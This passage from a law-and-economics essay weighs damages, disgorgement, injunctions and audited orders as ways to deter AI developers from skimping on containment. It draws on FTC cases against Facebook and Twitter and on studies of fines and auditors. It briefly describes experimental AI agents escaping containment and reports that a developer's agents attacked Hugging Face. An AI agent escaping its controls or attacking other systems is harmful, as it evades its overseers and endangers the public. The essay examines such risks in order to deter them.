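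Liability based on harm also deters better than disgorgement when an act only sometimes causes harm, as long as the defendant can pay. In another of the paper's examples, an act brings in $100 and has a 50% chance of causing $500 of harm. If the person gives up the gain only when the harm occurs, the expected payment is $50, so the act is still profitable. If the person has to pay for the harm instead, the expected payment is $250, which is enough to deter the act.

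### Charging for skipped precautions

Cooter and Porat (2015), in *Disgorgement Damages for Accidents*, proposed a measure that allows for luck without requiring the injurer to pay for the whole harm. Damages would equal what the injurer saved by not taking a precaution, divided by the probability of liability:

*D* = *B* / *p*

*B* is the saving and *p* is again the probability of having to pay. The formula is the same as for a multiple of the gain, except that it uses only the cost of the missing precaution. The paper describes the result as the minimum liability that gives injurers efficient incentives to take care.

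*Torts and Restitution* (Cooter and Porat, 2019) gives the example of a doctor who skips a test costing 20 that would have prevented side effects costing the patient 100. Under ordinary negligence law, the doctor would owe 100. If liability is certain, a charge just above 20 is enough to remove the reason for skipping the test.

Suppose a developer saves $50 million by not building proper containment for its experimental agents. Without containment, there is a 10% chance that an agent escapes and does serious damage, and if that happens, a 50% chance that the victims win in court. The probability of liability is 5%, so damages would be $50 million / 0.05 = $1 billion. The developer's expected payment is $50 million, the same amount it saved.

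The sum grows quickly as liability becomes less likely. The table assumes that the developer could pay at most $20 billion.

| Probability of liability | Damages for saving $50 million | Can the developer pay? |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 50% | $100 million | Yes |
| 5% | $1 billion | Yes |
| 0.5% | $10 billion | Yes |
| 0.05% | $100 billion | No |

The formula stops deterring when *p* is below *B* / *A* (here 0.25%, or 1 in 400), where *A* is the most the developer can pay. Ordinary damages stop deterring at the same point if the harm exceeds *A*, because the developer then expects to lose *p* × *A* under either rule. The formula therefore does not solve the problem of a disaster that would bankrupt the developer. It helps mainly in less extreme cases, where a developer could pay $1 billion and stay in business although the accident did $15 billion of harm. The victims would then recover only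 a fifteenth of their losses, which is a serious drawback if nobody else compensates them.

A developer pays the award only if an accident happens. Awards still deter when many companies run similar risks, because those that have accidents pay enough to deter the rest. But relying on payment after an accident is a flaw when the danger is a single catastrophe that the courts might not survive. The court also has to use the developer's own estimate of the probability of an accident. If it sets the award at $1 billion because it assumes a 5% chance, a developer that believed the chance was only 1% expected to pay $10 million and had no reason to spend $50 million on containment.

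The idea works better if a public authority can charge a developer for skipping a precaution without waiting for an accident. If auditors find half of all such failures, *p* is 50%, and a developer that saved $50 million would be charged only $100 million. But a court of equity could take only the $50 million saved, so the other $50 million would have to be a statutory penalty.

The formula also does little to limit how many dangerous tests a developer runs. Cooter and Porat acknowledge that smaller damages typically lead injurers to do more of the risky activity. A developer might contain each experiment well and then run ten times as many.

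### Prices and vetoes

Damages and disgorgement put a price on breaking the law, whereas an injunction lets the plaintiff refuse to allow the conduct. The usual terms for this difference come from Calabresi and Melamed (1972), *Property Rules, Liability Rules, and Inalienability*. Under a property rule, anyone who wants a right must buy it at a price the owner accepts, while a liability rule lets them take or destroy it by paying an amount the state sets. A house usually has both kinds of protection, because a neighbour needs the owner's agreement to buy it but the government can take it for a road and pay compensation.

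An injunction enforces a property rule. The neighbours of the Atlantic cement plant would have won an injunction under New York's old law, but the court applied a liability rule instead and let the company pay permanent damages. Under a property rule, the court doesn't have to value the harm, which is a great advantage when the harm is a small chance of a catastrophe. A property rule also changes the bargaining, because a developer facing damages will offer roughly what the plaintiff might win, while one facing an injunction will offer up to what the delay would cost it.

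Cooter and Porat explain why giving victims the right to stop an activity works badly when there are many of them. Each can hold out for a large payment, and a useful project may never go ahead. The law therefore often lets people impose risks on others without their consent and makes them pay for the harm. Nobody could develop an AI model if 40 million people each had to agree. An attorney general who negotiates for all of them avoids the problem. The case for vetoes is unsettled even when there are only two parties. *Optional Law in Property* describes a series of articles arguing that property rules, which give owners a veto, are not the more efficient choice when bargaining is easy.

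As with deletion orders, a single private plaintiff could sell the veto to the developer and leave the public in danger. Calabresi and Melamed's third category, the inalienable right, would prevent that because the law forbids its holder to sell it. A court could get close to this by stating that a safety order stays in force until the judge lifts it, whatever the parties agree.

### What an injunction costs a company in a race

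An order that merely tells a company to obey the law is a weak deterrent, and the threat comes mostly from what accompanies the order. If a judge makes a developer build the containment it should have had two years earlier, the developer pays what a careful company would already have paid and keeps the benefit of having waited.

Delay is usually the largest cost. Suppose a new model would earn $200 million a month after running costs, and a court might delay its release for three months because of poor containment. The delay would cost the developer $600 million, so a 1-in-12 chance of it would cancel out the $50 million the developer saved on containment. If the court could only take back the $50 million, the developer would have to be certain of losing it for the threat to have the same effect.

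When developers are racing each other, a delay can cost one of them more than the revenue it misses in the meantime, since customers may sign long contracts with a competitor and never return. But the size of this loss has little to do with how dangerous the model is. Delaying a popular and fairly safe product might cost a billion dollars, while stopping a reckless experiment on an unreleased model might cost almost nothing. OpenAI halted training of its most capable models for less than two weeks in September without a court order, so developers can evidently bear a short pause. Fear of an injunction could even lead a developer to release a model's weights before anyone sues, because a court can do very little about the copies after that.

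The prospect of delay also gives plaintiffs bargaining power, much as the threat of deletion does. That power is useful if the plaintiff will accept only better monitoring, but if the plaintiff wants money, it can make a weak claim valuable without making anyone safer.

Lawsuits can also deter companies by exposing their internal documents, as Musk's suit exposed OpenAI's. A developer that expects outsiders to read its safety reports has a reason to fix the problems they describe, but also a reason to write fewer reports. Courts can punish a company for destroying evidence once it expects a lawsuit, but they can't easily punish it for never having tested something. An order or statute that requires particular tests and records would reduce the temptation to skip them.

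Finally, the threat of a court order may move risky work elsewhere. American courts can generally order a company under their authority to stop doing something abroad, so a developer would not escape simply by renting a foreign data centre. But its customers and researchers could move to a rival that no American court can reach. If that rival is twice as dangerous for the same amount of work, halting the first company increases the total risk if more than half of its work moves. An order to improve containment is less likely to drive work away than an order to halt, because the developer can comply by spending $50 million and continue to compete.

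### Facebook and Twitter under orders

Two social media companies deceived users about privacy and settled with the FTC, accepting orders about their conduct. According to the agency, both later did something similar.

Facebook's 2012 order barred it from misrepresenting how it handled personal data and required it to run a privacy programme and hire an outside assessor to check the programme every two years. According to Chopra, then an FTC commissioner, Facebook announced in 2014 that outside apps could no longer collect data about a user's friends, but it let existing apps continue for at least another year, and some favoured developers were still doing it in 2018. He adds that internal documents showed the company was more lenient with apps that spent more on advertising, and that the accounting firm PricewaterhouseCoopers was assessing Facebook's compliance during this time.

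In July 2019 Facebook agreed to pay a $5 billion penalty, about 9% of its 2018 revenue and 23% of its profit. Simons, Phillips and Wilson (2019), in *Statement of Chairman Joe Simons and Commissioners Noah Joshua Phillips*, defended the settlement as an important deterrent. The commissioners doubted that a judge would have ordered anything close to it. The largest penalty a court had awarded in an FTC consumer case was $168 million, against the satellite television company Dish Network, although the theoretical maximum was more than $727 billion.

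Chopra dissented, partly because the majority had published no estimate of what Facebook gained. This is a strong objection. If Facebook had seen a 20% chance of paying $5 billion, the penalty would have deterred only violations worth less than $1 billion, and nobody outside the company can tell whether these were worth more. *Facebook’s $5 Billion Privacy Fine Almost Certainly Too High*, from the free-market think tank CEI, takes the opposite view and argues that the penalty was excessive. Facebook's share price rose when the press reported the settlement, though the company had already warned investors to expect a penalty of up to $5 billion.

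The new order was meant to deter individuals as well as the company. Mark Zuckerberg, Facebook's chief executive, had to certify every quarter that its privacy programme complied, and Simons and colleagues note that a false certificate could bring him civil and criminal penalties. Personal liability matters because shareholders pay a company's fine, while the executives who chose to take the risk may lose little. But the settlement also released Facebook's officers from liability for earlier violations of the 2012 order, and Chopra objected to this release. In 2023 the FTC accused the company, by then called Meta, of failing to comply fully with the new order, and Meta disputed the accusation.

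Twitter's first FTC order, from 2011, forbade it to misrepresent how it protected users' private information. From 2014 to 2019, more than 140 million people gave Twitter a phone number or email address that it said would help secure their accounts. The FTC alleged that Twitter also let advertisers use these details to target ads at these people. In May 2022, Twitter agreed to pay $150 million, just over $1 per user. That was about 3% of its 2021 revenue, according to the Free Speech Project's *Twitter pays $150 million settlement for breaking privacy rules*. The penalty came eight years after the conduct began. If a company's cost of capital is 10% a year, that delay makes the penalty equivalent to paying about $70 million at the start.

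Twitter said in 2019 that the misuse had been inadvertent. If so, no penalty could have deterred a decision to misuse the data, because nobody made that decision. The threat of a larger penalty might still have made Twitter check more carefully where the phone numbers went. Most of OpenAI's known incidents were also inadvertent. For example, nobody at the company told its agents to attack Hugging Face.

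These two cases show that an order with an outside assessor can be in force for years while violations continue. They do not show that orders usually fail, because the FTC has many companies under order and the ones that comply rarely make the news. The first order also cost each company little. Polonetsky points out in *Statement by FPF CEO Jules Polonetsky* that the FTC typically cannot fine a company for a privacy violation unless it has broken an existing order or a specific statute. A company that has broken neither therefore faces little penalty for a first violation, and a single violation by a frontier developer might do great damage.

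### Studies of fines and inspections in other industries

Researchers have measured deterrence more carefully in industries where violations are common and recorded. Shimshack and Ward, in *Regulator Reputation, Enforcement, and Environmental Compliance* (2005), studied more than 200 large American pulp and paper mills over several years. They compared how often mills broke their water pollution limits before and after regulators fined a mill in the same state. An additional fine cut violations across the state by about two-thirds in the following year. Mills that were not fined improved almost as much as the mill that was. Sanctions without a fine, such as warning letters and administrative orders, had no detectable effect.

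That suggests penalties deter, but orders with no money attached may not, although a warning letter is much weaker than an injunction, which a judge can enforce through contempt. Mills also had to measure and report their discharges every month, so regulators found out about most violations. Nobody has comparable monthly figures for escapes by AI agents.

Damage to a company's reputation can cost it more than legal penalties do, but this seems to depend on whom the company harmed. *The Cost to Firms of Cooking the Books* (Karpoff, Lee and Martin, 2008) examined 585 companies that American authorities pursued for misstating their accounts between 1978 and 2002. Legal penalties averaged $23.5 million per company, and the paper estimated from the fall in share prices that lost reputation cost the companies more than 7.5 times as much. *The Reputational Penalties for Environmental Violations*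 (Karpoff, Lott and Wehrly, 2005) used a similar method to study 478 violations by listed companies from 1980 to 2000. The companies' market value fell by about as much as the legal penalties, which suggests that the violations did almost no damage to their reputations.

The likely explanation is that investors and customers avoid a company that has cheated them, while victims of pollution often had no dealings with the polluter that they could end. An AI developer could do either kind of harm. A business that lets the developer's agents into its computers would care a great deal if the developer had lied about controlling them, but might care much less if an experiment had put strangers at risk. Both studies measure what companies lost after a violation, so any deterrent effect on other companies has to be inferred.

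The best evidence on outside auditors comes from an experiment in the Indian state of Gujarat, where certain factories must hire private firms to report on their pollution. In *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms*, Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues (2013) randomly divided 473 factories into two groups. Factories in one group kept choosing and paying their own auditors. For the other group, the researchers assigned auditors at random, paid them from a central fund and rechecked some of their readings. Those auditors were 80% less likely to report falsely that a factory met the limit, and the factories reduced their pollution. The result supports Chopra's complaint that a company's paid assessor often lacks independence. It also suggests that a court should choose an AI developer's auditor and set the fee, even if the developer pays the bill.

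More inspections did not help much without a credible threat of punishment. In a related experiment with 960 factories in Gujarat, some of the same researchers roughly doubled inspections at half of them. The inspectors found more violations, but the regulator rarely imposed heavier penalties, and average pollution did not fall significantly.

No study appears to have measured how injunctions, disgorgement or other equitable remedies affect AI developers. The two California suits are less than a month old, and there are only a few frontier developers to compare. Researchers could eventually count escapes before and after a court order, but a drop would be hard to interpret if the counts came from the developers.
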